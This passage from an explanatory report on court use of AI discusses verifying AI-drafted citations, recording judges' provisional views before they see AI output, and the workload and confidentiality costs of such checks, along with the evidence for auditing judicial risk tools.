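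Checking a citation involves three steps. The checker first looks up the reference and compares the name, court and year. They then search the decision for any quoted words, and finally read enough of it to see whether it supports the claim. The first step is enough to expose an invented precedent such as *Marriage of Twigg*, but finding the errors in the New Jersey ruling required the other two.

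Software can do much of the first two steps, but a person has to do the third. The checker should not have written the draft and should work from a legal database, not from another court document. Knowing where AI was used also helps. Guidelines in New South Wales tell judges to verify research done with generative AI and to require their staff to disclose such use, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*.

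Sampling is a poor way to check citations in a single ruling. If one of 30 authorities is false, checking ten at random gives a one-in-three chance of finding it. Opening all 30 takes two and a half hours at five minutes each. That much time may be reasonable for an injunction that suspends a state law, but for a routine order it could cancel the time saved by using AI. A court could instead allow AI drafting only for rulings that cite few authorities.

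Even a complete citation check does not cover false statements about the case itself, such as the invented plaintiffs in Mississippi. Omissions are even harder to find because the checker must know what the draft should have contained.

### Deciding before seeing the output

A court can also change the order in which a judge receives information. One possible procedure has four steps:

1. The judge reads the case material and records a provisional result with a short reason.
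2. The software then reveals the AI output.
3. The judge makes the final decision and gives reasons, whether or not it matches the output.
4. The system logs the provisional view, the output and the final decision.

The experiments on the order of advice had mixed results, so the procedure may not do much to protect the final decision. It is more clearly useful for measurement, because it records what the judge thought before seeing the output. The Dutch probation service could not reconstruct this information for OxRec.

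Two hypothetical courts each decided 200 cases, and in each court 180 final decisions matched the AI output, an override rate of 10%. In the first court, judges initially disagreed with the output in 50 cases and switched to it in 30 of them (60%). In the second, they initially disagreed in 22 cases and switched in 2 (9%). A second person could review the records of the cases where judges switched, to see whether the output had corrected a mistake or introduced one.

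Judges who must explain why they agree with an AI system's output may soon use the same sentence in every case. An explanation is more useful if it has to name a fact and where it appears in the file, such as a jail log on page 40, although the record itself may be wrong.

The procedure suits scores and recommendations better than summaries, because a judge would have to read the whole file before seeing the summary. More realistically, the judge could first list the disputed questions from the parties' arguments, then check whether the summary covers each one. A clerk could also read the full file in a random sample of cases and check the summary for omissions.

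### Workload, cost and confidentiality

A review that takes three extra minutes per case would add 1,000 hours of judges' time a year in a court with 20,000 cases. It would lengthen a five-minute bail hearing by 60%. Courts often adopt these tools because they are short of the people a review procedure needs. For example, *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) describes an algorithm for assessing intimate partner violence in the Basque Country as a response to a lack of human experts.

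Using the procedure in a random tenth of cases would reduce the time needed to 100 hours and still show how often judges switch. The software would have to select the cases before showing the output, so judges would know which ones were being studied. They might take more care with those cases, which could make everyday review look better than it is.

Confidentiality is harder to resolve. The Victorian Law Reform Commission heard that judges in the Australian state worry about their privacy and reputation if their AI searches and prompts become known. A judge's provisional view is even more sensitive, because a losing party could use it to argue that the AI had changed the judge's mind. Under guidance in England and Wales, judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. If judges expect the log to become public, they may record only vague first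 views.

Courts could keep two records. The first would hold the AI system's inputs, software version and output, and an appeal court could order its release. The second would hold the judge's provisional views, and only a court auditor could use it, and only for statistics. Sealing the second record would protect the judge's freedom to reconsider, but a litigant could not use it to show that the output had influenced the decision. In a small court, even statistics could identify an individual judge.

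### Which checks have evidence behind them

Recalculation and local validation have the strongest record because both have uncovered problems. Recalculation measured the effect of OxRec's coding mistakes, and validation showed that the missed-court score worked badly in Pennington County. In the Netherlands, comparing databases exposed conviction records with doubtful identities, though the comparison did not test the inputs to a risk score. Lawyers have found invented citations by looking them up, but mostly after a court had relied on them.

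The provisional-view procedure has only indirect support, from experiments that did not involve judges or test the full four-step version. Support for datasheets, model cards, user logs and correction by defendants comes mainly from recommendations and from what went wrong without them. The Dutch inspectors recommend re-verifying software after every change, and the Catalan auditors recommend automatic reports on accuracy and bias at least every six months. Both groups were responding to weaknesses they had found, but neither tested whether its proposal works.
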